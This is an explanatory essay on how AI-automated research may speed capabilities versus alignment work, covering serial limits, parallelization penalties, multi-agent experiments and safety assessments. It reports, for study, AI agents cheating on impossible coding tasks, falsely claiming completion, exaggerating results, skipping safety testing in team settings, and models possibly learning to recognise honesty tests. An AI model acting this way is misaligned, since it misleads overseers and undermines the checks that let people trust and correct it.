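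What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises as fast as the amount of AI research effort, progress explodes as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't keep accelerating it.

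Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, and argues mainly that nobody can predict when without knowing this limit, which researchers have "barely" studied. One way to measure it would be to give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see when extra agents stop helping. Another would be to check which of the improvements people have already made to such a model work only in combination with earlier ones, since those that work independently could have come in any order.

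In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows why the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, matters so much. In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The model predicts infinitely fast computers after four years.

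Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, about the length of a large training run. After four years, computers have doubled in speed only five times, making them 32 times faster. From then on, they become 16 times faster every year. This is still extremely fast, but the growth rate has stopped rising. Ord proves more generally that progress can't become infinite in a finite time if rounds have a minimum length, however much each one achieves. Progress can still grow faster than exponentially if later rounds bring bigger gains.

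A minimum time between AI generations constrains how an intelligence explosion ends more than whether it starts. This minimum depends on which part of the technology AI is improving. Making a new kind of chip takes years and training a new model takes months, but developers can change the software around an existing model much faster.

### Does safety research need more time in sequence?

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, argued that alignment research needs time for steps that must happen in sequence, and that capabilities research uses up this time. He was responding to researchers whose work advances both fields and who consider it worthwhile because it advances alignment more.

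The argument uses a simplified example in which aligning an AI as capable as people would take 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If such an AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings it forward by two years would make success impossible, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

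In this example, the sequential work is only a tenth of the labor, but it determines how long the project takes. This is why Soares rejects the hope that a rush of new researchers could solve alignment once dangerous AI is close. They would add many person-years of labor, but only a few calendar years would be left for the sequential work.

Soares bases the claim that alignment contains problems that must be worked on in sequence on the history of science. Einstein spent years developing general relativity, and the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck spent years rebuilding the concepts of algebraic geometry. Sometimes a field needs a new generation of researchers who learn the old framework well enough to see what is wrong with it. Soares thinks alignment needs new theory of this kind about how minds pursue goals. He thinks many people can observe the behavior of existing models at the same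 time, however.

The 25-year figure is invented, and historical examples can't show how long the real problems would take. Whether the argument applies today depends on what AI can do for theory, how much of alignment needs theory, and how much sequential work remains in capabilities research.

#### Can fast AI compress serial thought?

AI can, in principle, speed up research that has to happen in sequence. Soares's argument shows that extra people can't shorten a chain of thought. But an AI that thinks 30 times faster would get through 25 years of thinking in ten months. In the first section's terms, his example rules out parallel labor acceleration but not serial labor acceleration.

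The AI would have to be good enough at theory, and people would have to understand and trust what it produced. A new generation's fresh view might also be hard to reproduce, because copies of one AI tend to share biases. Trammell considers this a severe limitation today but expects developers to be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

The same AI would speed up capabilities research as well, so it still matters which field finishes first. Suppose that when fast AI arrives, alignment theory needs another ten years of human thought and dangerous AI is two years away at the normal pace. At 30 times human speed, the theory takes four months. If capabilities research speeds up only fivefold because it has to wait for training runs, dangerous AI arrives in just under five months. The theory is ready before then, but if people need three more months to follow and check it, they finish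 too late. These numbers are invented, but they show that the time people need to follow and check a theory can matter more than the time AI needs to produce it.

#### Do experiments on small models have short loops?

Many safety experiments study a model that already exists, so they don't need to wait for a large training run. A researcher can test how a model behaves in an invented situation, change the situation and test it again on the same day. Soares accepted that work that stays close to such observations is easier to divide among people. His argument is therefore strongest if alignment needs a new theory, and much weaker if practical methods that improve with each model are enough. Some of his critics hope that methods good enough to align the next generation of AI would let it help align the one after.

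Short loops are useful only if the results carry over to more capable models, and in safety research, as in capabilities research, they can fail to. According to one reply to Soares, researchers can interpret most parts of a large image-recognition network but not those of a very small one trained on handwritten digits. For questions like this, safety researchers have to wait until a model is capable enough to study. If they need to test a method on the most capable model, they wait for the same training run as capabilities researchers.

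#### Does capabilities research wait longer?

Capabilities researchers probably wait longer for training runs than safety researchers do, because they need those runs to see whether an idea works at full size, while safety researchers can often start from a finished model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but it is unclear how well this works for the largest ones.

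This also weakens Soares's claim about lost time. One commenter pointed out that capabilities research may have its own sequential part. If so, a project that only adds to the parallel part doesn't bring dangerous AI any closer. Soares's argument works best if capabilities research needs few new ideas and mostly has to scale up what already exists. But then capabilities research depends heavily on large training runs, which faster thinking can't shorten.

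Nobody has measured the sequential share of either safety or capabilities research. Researchers could take a sample of finished projects from both fields, record which results and ideas each step needed, and add up the time along the longest chain. They would also have to check which of those steps had to happen in that order, since the image-recognition agent could have run most of its 42 initial experiments in parallel. For now, the experiments that people can already time suggest that capabilities research involves longer waits. The opposite could be true if alignment turns out to need a lot of new theory.

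## How much do more AI researchers working in parallel add?

Once a company has an AI that can do research, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. But even on work that doesn't have to happen in sequence, the copies lose some of their effort to repeating each other's work and fitting their results together. Models of AI research usually describe this loss with a single number, the parallelization penalty λ. If one researcher supplies one unit of labor, N researchers working at once supply:

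effective labor = N^λ

At λ = 1 there is no loss, and at λ = 0 extra researchers add nothing. A lower λ therefore means a larger penalty, despite the name.

| λ | Labor of 1,000 copies | Gain from doubling the team | Copies needed to match one researcher working ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 1.6 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 1.2 | about 2,150 |
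| 0.2 | 4 | 1.15 | 100,000 |

One researcher who works ten times faster avoids this penalty, because there is nobody to coordinate with. In Redwood Research's terms, a parallel labor acceleration of X is worth a serial labor acceleration of only X^λ. At λ = 0.3, the faster researcher is therefore worth more than 1,000 copies working at normal speed.

Gains from speed and from parallel copies multiply. If N copies each work v times as fast as a person, effective labor is v × N^λ. A company that could run half as many copies at twice the speed would increase its effective labor by a factor of 2^(1−λ), or about 1.4 at λ = 0.5.

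### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have long used this exponent in models of how research drives growth. In the version that Charles Jones published in 1995, the level of technology, A, depends on the number of researchers, L:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as earlier researchers use up the easy ones. A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, a loss economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

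Trammell explains why duplicated work adds less in research than in manufacturing. A second factory that copies the first doubles the supply of goods, but a second laboratory that writes the same paper adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first paper.

λ is hard to estimate from history because long-run data only determine the ratio λ/β. For technology to grow at a steady rate g while the number of researchers grows at rate n, the model requires λn = βg. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%. The ratio λ/β must then be 0.5, but λ could be 1 with a β of 2, or 0.3 with a β of 0.6, and both pairs fit the past equally well. If a company suddenly had 1,000 times as many researchers, progress would become 1,000 times faster with the first pair and about eight times faster with the second.

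This matters less for whether progress keeps accelerating, which depends on the balance between λ and β. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* combines the two effects into one parameter for the returns to research and treats the initial speedup from automation as a separate input. More efficient AI acts like population growth, because the same computers can run more AI researchers. According to Tadepalli, if the labor they supply grows in proportion to A^η, progress keeps accelerating only if λη is greater than β. Halving λ therefore doubles the η that acceleration requires.

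### Which values do forecasters use?

The broadest evidence comes from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), which pooled published estimates from the economics literature. The average exponent was around 0.2, which would make 1,000 researchers worth four. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be representative. Studies that counted researchers, which is closer to the case of AI copies, tended to find higher values than studies that measured research effort in other ways.

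These estimates may be too pessimistic for a single AI company. Competing firms hide results from one another and often repeat each other's work, which AI copies inside one company have no reason to do. But no economy has multiplied its researchers by 1,000 in a year, so applying any historical estimate to such an increase is an extrapolation.

Forecasters of AI progress mostly choose milder penalties than the average λ of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found. The AI Futures Project's model sets λ at about 0.5 for coding labor, so a parallel gain of 16 counts as a serial gain of 4. The forecasters say that only some of the model's parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In the discussion of the slow corporations, Greenblatt used 0.4, which was roughly the harshest penalty he had heard of and which he believed came from studies of software engineering. At 0.4,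 having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to working about five times as fast.

An influential 2023 model by Tom Davidson sets λ to 0.7. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* tests the model with λ at 0.1, where 1,000 researchers working in parallel make only about twice as much progress as one. The change delays full automation by about five years under Davidson's best-guess settings, which had put it in 2040, and by two years under his aggressive settings, which had put it in 2027. These dates are old, but the test shows that λ can shift a forecast by years.

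None of these values comes from watching AI agents do research. Forecasters also know little about how strongly research output responds to *better* AI, a related number that could partly replace λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports "almost no evidence" on its value. In the paper's model, AI progress at Anthropic would sustain its own acceleration if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%, but studies of AI tools rarely report results in a form that would let anyone check for such a gain.

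### Why extra researchers add less

Duplication is the easiest cause to calculate. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. Ten researchers will cover between nine and ten different ideas on average. A hundred will cover 63, and a thousand will cover nearly all 100.

In this example, the penalty increases as the team grows. Going from 10 researchers to 100 is equivalent to a λ of about 0.8, and going from 100 to 1,000 is equivalent to a λ of 0.2. Beyond 1,000, more researchers add nothing until somebody thinks of new ideas. The formula N^λ has no such limit, so Trammell thinks it fails for very large numbers of AI researchers.

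Researchers can avoid duplication by telling each other what they are doing, but this takes time. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 1,000 has almost 500,000. Managers and written plans reduce the number of conversations, but they also leave some people knowing less about what others have found.

The team also has to merge its results. Two improvements to a training method may cancel each other out, or one may stop working when the other is added. If ten agents each find one improvement, there are 1,024 combinations, and the team has to decide which ones to test.

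Finally, extra researchers share the same computers and reviewers. Forethought points out that a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once. Under Redwood Research's formula, in which research speed depends on labor^0.55, a company that multiplied its research workforce by 100 without buying more compute would speed up its research 3.5-fold at λ = 0.5 and 2.1-fold at λ = 0.3. These figures might be too low, because estimates of λ may already reflect researchers having to share equipment, and a model with a separate term for compute would then count the same shortage twice.

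### What is different about copies of one model?

Copies of a model tend to favor the same ideas. In the earlier example of a field with 100 ideas, if each copy had a 50% chance of picking one of the same five favorites, a hundred copies would cover 44 ideas on average instead of 63. Trammell gives an example from physics, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

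Shared blind spots also make copies less useful as reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. If they are copies that always miss the same errors, 20% get through no matter how many copies review the work.

But copies can coordinate much more easily than people can. A new copy starts with everything the others learned in training, and it can read their code, logs and notes without months of onboarding. If the hundred copies in the example kept a shared list of who was testing what, they could cover all 100 ideas. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers a project can use when AI takes over from people. He also notes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start a competing company.

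The values of λ from human research may therefore be too high or too low for AI. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well developers organize the agents, since the shared list helps only if the agents use it.

### More copies shorten only the automated steps

Coding and analysis take up 50 days of the 100-day project from the first section. If one AI does this work at a person's pace, a thousand copies would shorten those 50 days to 1.6 at λ = 0.5, and the whole project would take 51.6 days. At λ = 0.3, the work would take 6.3 days and the project 56.3. Using a million copies at λ = 0.5 would save only another day and a half.

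A researcher who worked ten times faster at everything, including framing and review, would finish in 32.5 days. No number of extra copies that help only with coding and analysis can match that.

The value of λ therefore matters little when the gated share is large, but it matters more when AI can do nearly all of the work. With a gated share of 0.05, a thousand copies would make the project 12.5 times as fast at λ = 0.5 but only 5.9 times as fast at λ = 0.3.

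### How nine AI researchers shared their work

Some of the best evidence on teams of AI researchers comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study of a safety problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Each copy had its own workspace but could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code with the others and have its results scored automatically.

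Communication alone didn't keep the agents from pursuing similar ideas. Wen and colleagues compared two teams, one whose agents each started with a different research direction and one whose agents received none. The directions were deliberately vague. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent received a suggestion to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another to give some training examples more weight.

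To measure diversity, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's ideas at each point:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of agents working on a given family. If all nine agents work on the same family, the entropy is zero. If each works on a different one, it is about 3.2 bits.

In the team without directions, entropy fell quickly as the agents settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions kept trying diverse approaches, improved faster and reached a higher final score. Crowding made the extra agents in the undirected team less useful, but that team still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline.

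More detailed instructions led to worse results. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas again clustered around self-training, and many that sounded good didn't work. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test before a full experiment.

How the agents shared their findings mattered too. Wen and colleagues tried a database that agents could search by keyword, a more flexible search tool on a remote server, and a copy of all findings in each agent's workspace. The local copies worked best. Agents using the remote tool still typed short keyword-like queries, but with local copies they could browse and find results they wouldn't have known to search for. These lessons about instructions and sharing come from development runs that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale.

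The experiment's two main teams both had nine agents, so comparing them shows how to get more out of nine agents but doesn't provide an estimate of λ. The ten specialist agents from the previous section finished about eight times as many trials as a single agent, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.9. But this estimate counts trials, many of which may have tested similar ideas.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Whether this is realistic depends on λ. Their nine agents worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each. With no penalty, 1,000 agents could supply the same effective labor in 48 minutes. At λ = 0.5 they would need more than eight hours, and at λ = 0.3 about 22. A single training run in this experiment took up to two hours, so eight hours would fit only about four such runs in a row. The larger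 team would have to replace a long series of experiments with a few rounds of many experiments run in parallel.

### When nobody checks the whole result

A team of agents can also produce worse work than one agent because each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams met business goals better than a single agent on 12 software and consulting tasks, but behaved less ethically or safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

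In the main experiment, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both requirements. Treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so treating 95% of them would exceed the budget.

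Srinivasan and colleagues gave this task to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program among eight coders. They repeated most versions about 30 times. The table compares the teams' safety scores with those of a single agent using the same model. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases that the program caught.

| Model | Change in safety score, in percentage points |
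|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

Better models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, losing 3 points while the other models lost 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's behavior on one other task.

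The main cause in the sepsis experiment seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Coders who did notice sometimes treated the problem as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model identify these behaviors in the transcripts. Testing, noticing and fixing together accounted for 84% of the average difference between teams and single agents.

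That figure is a statistical association, and the link was weaker for the news recommender. The stronger evidence is that changing who was responsible changed the result. In the most reliable version, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole program and named one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had a gap of 8 points.

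Most other remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat on the sepsis task. The gap remained when agents reviewed each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and when every coder was told that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. The safety document on its own helped a little because the agents wrote more cautious code, though they didn't test the program more often.

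These were software and consulting tasks, and all the agents were Claude models, so the size of the effect in research is unknown. But a research team could easily have the same problem. One agent might clean the data, another train the model and a third write the analysis, all correctly, while nobody checks whether the experiment supports the conclusion. A lead who checks the whole result can prevent this, but that check can't start until the parts are ready, and adding more agents doesn't shorten it.

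### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares, who argued that alignment needs time for sequential work, has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers can't finish the work in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with a promising vision starts a separate program instead of speeding up an existing one. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might make such a researcher about twice as fast. Soares tried several times to get these researchers to lead work in the same direction, and failed.

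Soares illustrates this with a simple model in which every research program takes 30 years to succeed. However many programs start, the solution arrives 30 years after the first one began. He acknowledges that real programs differ in length, so additional ones help at least a little.

Running more research programs in parallel can help quite a lot if their lengths vary widely. Suppose each program would take between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One program takes 30 years on average. With four, the fastest finishes after 18 years on average, and with nine, after 14. Adding more programs can't bring this below 10 years. More programs also make success more likely when each one might fail. If each has a 10% chance of ever working, ten independent programs have a 65% chance that at least one does.

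Soares's explanation might not apply to AIs because it depends on differences between people. He thinks few people have an intuition that can guide them toward a solution, and that each new person's intuition points somewhere else. Copies of one AI would share an intuition, so they might find it much easier to work on the same program. But they would cover fewer programs, and if their shared intuition were wrong, they would all fail together.

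Wen and colleagues see the field very differently, reporting "far more exciting research directions than researchers". If many directions are unexplored, new researchers can each take one and rarely duplicate work, at least until the directions run out. This is compatible with Soares's observation that people start separate programs. The disagreement is about whether the results of those programs accumulate. Separate studies of how to detect deception, supervise stronger models and test for dangerous abilities can each make AI safer on their own. If alignment instead requires one deep theory, a hundred separate attempts may get no closer to it than the best single attempt.

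Capabilities research has an advantage here because many small improvements to training can be combined, and researchers can check the combination against a benchmark. Some safety research has the same advantage. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents could see which of two methods scored higher and build on that one. On a fuzzy question, such as whether a model would stay honest in a new situation, two agents may reach opposite conclusions with no score to decide between them, and the team has to work out which is right before it can use either. Anthropic thinks fuzzy problems are more common in alignment than in capabilities research, which would give alignment a lower λ on average, even though some alignment problems divide very well among agents.

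The gain from adding researchers also depends on how many are already at work. At λ = 0.5, adding 100 copies to a group of 100 raises its effective labor by 41%, while adding them to a group of 10,000 raises it by only 0.5%. A small safety team can therefore gain much more from a fixed number of copies than a large capabilities team. If both teams grow by the same factor, their starting sizes no longer matter, and the team with the higher λ gains more.

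## Does safety research depend more on human judgment?

Two AI agents that disagree about which training method works better can try both and compare the scores. But if they disagree about whether a model would stay honest in a situation nobody has tested, someone has to weigh the arguments. As long as people don't trust AI to do this, each such question has to wait for a person to judge it. Safety research probably has more of these questions than capabilities research, and most of them come up when researchers decide what to measure, interpret the results and draw an overall conclusion. Much of the remaining work resembles capabilities research, so AI should speed it up by a similar amount.

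### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In November 2024, Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Proving a theorem and coding an experiment that someone has already designed are crisp tasks because experts reliably agree on whether the result is right. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy because the task has no clear criteria for success.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but almost everyone gets it right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. The history of science has many examples. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment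 by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

Physicists corrected their error because they could keep testing the idea. Psychologists have been less successful at correcting their errors because their hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment is in an even worse position, because researchers might discover that a conclusion was wrong by releasing a dangerous AI.

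Tasks that seem well defined can also require judgment. In automated red teaming, for example, AI agents try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and they have to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up each situation, how to interpret the model's response and what to report. Most of these choices may not matter much, but anyone who relies on the results needs to know which ones affected them.

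### One safety assessment, step by step

Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which AI agents run many of the experiments and people decide what the results mean. Suppose a company at this stage wants to know whether its next model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Its assessment might go like this:

| Step | What AI can do | What a person has to judge |
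|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Suggest definitions | Which behavior would count as scheming |
| Choose something to measure | List possible tests | Whether a test of honesty is a good stand-in for scheming |
| Build the test | Write the situations and the code | Whether the situations are varied enough, and whether the model could tell that it is a test |
| Run the test | All of it | Nothing, if the code works |
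| Read the transcripts | Flag suspicious answers | Whether an unclear answer was a lie or a mistake |
| Interpret the result | Calculate rates and compare models | Whether the model would behave the same way in real use |
| Combine it with other evidence | Summarize the studies | Whether the studies could all be wrong for the same reason |
| Reach a conclusion | Draft the assessment | Whether the evidence is strong enough to release the model |

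Suppose the company puts the model in 1,000 invented situations where lying would help it finish a task, and the model lies in 30 of them. The developers then train it to be honest in similar situations, and the number falls to zero. The model may have become more honest or learned to recognize this kind of test. The researchers would see zero lies in either case, so someone has to judge which explanation is more likely or think of an experiment to tell them apart. The company would still have to decide how strongly honesty in a test counts as evidence against scheming in real use.

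A capabilities team that tests a new training method does some of the same work, but a benchmark score is usually much closer to what the team wants to know. If the team misinterprets the score, a larger training run or disappointed customers will probably reveal the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the judgments in the right-hand column. Later, agents would invent their own metrics and assemble the whole assessment, and people would review the results as a funding body reviews those of a grant. People would then delay the work less. But a flaw in an agent's metric would carry over into every later study that used the metric. The company would also have to decide when the AI's judgment is good enough to rely on, which is another fuzzy task.

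### Ten reassuring papers

Researchers can reach a wrong conclusion even when every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of AI behavior, such as the idea that a model acts out a character it learned in training. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper has a 90% chance of looking reassuring if the model isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is. If the papers' errors are independent, ten reassuring papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

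Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, each paper has a 90% chance of looking reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten papers then leave a 9% probability of scheming, more than 5,000 times the earlier figure.

Ten more papers based on the same theory would still leave the probability at about 9%. In the production model, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero because more research of the same kind can't make up for a missing judgment about the theory. AI could produce the papers with very little effort, but the company's confidence should still depend on how carefully someone has examined the assumption the papers share.

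Reviewers also won't know about every shared assumption. The same AI may have written all the papers, the researchers may have used the same methods, or the reviewers may have the same biases. A shared assumption can suddenly stop being true. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

The company could base its assessment on a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to think through. But if an AI selects the papers, the company has to trust the AI's judgment about which ones matter.

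### Errors that reviewers miss

Human researchers also make mistakes and share biases, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI errors will be harder to find, partly because developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. This training removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

For example, suppose an AI's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. The developers then train the AI until it makes only eight obvious errors, but it still makes 20 subtle ones. Reviewers now find about nine errors and miss about 19. The AI seems to them to have improved eightfold, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by only about a quarter.

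AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. In the future, AI may also support its conclusions with arguments that people can't follow.

There are signs that AI work already looks better than it is. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often exaggerated what they had achieved on difficult tasks and skipped the hard parts without saying so. Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if they weren't told what kind to look for. In some runs where the model cheated, it accomplished less but its work looked better.

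These are mostly one person's impressions of older models on unusually hard tasks. Tests with impossible tasks provide firmer numbers. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of attempts. Testers could count these cases because they knew no honest solution existed. In safety research, people often don't know the right answer, so they can't count errors in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more undetected errors from AI than from people, but they don't estimate how many.

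### Claims that are unsafe to verify

Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment and capabilities research differ in what they can safely learn from experiments. For example, the most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but much less informative. Most research involves some trade-off between safety and information, and it may be much worse in alignment.

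Capabilities researchers have good options between the two extremes. Someone who wants to train an AI to make money could score it on imaginary trades, then on trades with real money, and finally on the value of a whole company. Each step is riskier than the last but closer to the real goal. Similarly, it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea for a new training method is good, but benchmark scores eventually show whether it is. If the idea is bad, the researchers have lost some time and computing power.

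Alignment researchers may not have a test that is both safe and informative. Testing directly whether a method can align a superintelligent AI would require building one and seeing what it does. Rewarding AI researchers for work that looks good to human evaluators would be safer, but this brings back the problem of errors that evaluators miss. Griffin claims only that capabilities researchers can find out fairly safely whether they have succeeded, not that improving capabilities is itself safe.

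How much this matters depends on whether findings about today's models carry over to much more capable ones. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a safety method that works on one will probably still work on the next. One commenter found this reassuring because AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and more frequent releases have made the gaps between models smaller. But if capabilities jump suddenly, results from the last test that could be run safely could be a poor guide to how the first dangerous system will behave.

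Another commenter asked who would check the complete argument that a powerful AI is safe. A mathematician could check the proofs and engineers could check the design, but the commenter wouldn't risk the world on dividing the work that way. Someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together, a check that teams of AI coders tended to skip in the sepsis experiment.

### Which safety work resembles capabilities research?

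Much safety research is easier to check than this. In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Safety example | Capabilities example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-driven | Whether a number improves | Reducing how often a model flatters its users | Reducing a model's errors in predicting text |
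| Empirical | With experiments, and predictions that new experiments can test | Finding out what part of a network does | Finding out why a method fails on larger models |
| Conceptual | By thinking and arguing | Deciding what evidence would establish that a model is safe | Rare, because most ideas eventually face a test |

The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments. He does count philosophy, and philosophers have a poor record of settling their disagreements.

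Carlsmith thinks AI could automate empirical safety research about as easily as research in biology or physics. He is cautiously optimistic that such automation would be enough to develop trustworthy AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances. That AI could then help with the conceptual work. But even in this plan, someone has to combine the experimental results into an overall judgment of the risk.

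One critic replied that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The critic had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signaling chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The critic explained the difference by arguing that one experiment hadn't measured reabsorption, because the chemicals leave the gap between brain cells before the cells reabsorb them.

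Carlsmith answered that people could test an explanation like this once an AI had suggested it. The critic agreed that people can usually verify a problem an AI points out. But they can't easily verify an AI's report that a study has no such problem. This is a serious difficulty for safety assessments, which need to establish that nobody has overlooked anything important.

#### Science, concepts and engineering

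*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field slightly differently. Empirical alignment research is designing and running experiments once researchers know what they are aiming for. Conceptual alignment research is working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is the engineering that makes a particular model more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

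Empirical alignment research requires nearly the same abilities as capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects AI to become good at both together and sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment work. But he counts benchmark design as conceptual work, and in practice it is closely tied to the experiments and often the hardest part of them. Good measures become more valuable as experiments become easier to run, because an AI that could run a safety experiment in a day could still have to wait months for someone to work out what the experiment should measure.

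AI can do much of the work in safety research where good measures already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems that public benchmarks measure, such as deception. They contrast these problems with alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

#### Turning worries into questions

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main limits on alignment research are formalization (turning a vague worry into a precise question) and strategic judgment about which questions matter. For example, many researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Before they can test for it, someone has to define it precisely enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing.

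Africa expects AI to automate a task sooner if people can check the result easily, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, there is plenty of training data and the work doesn't combine many fields. The forecasts therefore vary widely across alignment research.

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical work | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
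| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for a particular ability | AI keeps improving, but more slowly where results are hard to check |
| Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment | AI makes it about twice as fast, with no leap within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which risks to study | AI takes this over last |

If formalization took 40% of a project's original time and AI only doubled its speed, the whole project could go at most five times faster, even if everything else took no time. The 40% is hypothetical, but Africa reports that three of the five research agendas under consideration hadn't yet found the right precise questions. Africa found little quantitative evidence on formalization and relied mostly on other researchers' views.

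Part of the forecast now looks too cautious. Africa expected AI to automate mathematical theory 6 to 12 months later than machine-learning experiments. At the time, the best model solved 37.5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This doesn't refute the claim about formalization, because somebody has already stated the benchmark's problems precisely. If AI can quickly solve the problems people give it, choosing and stating those problems takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

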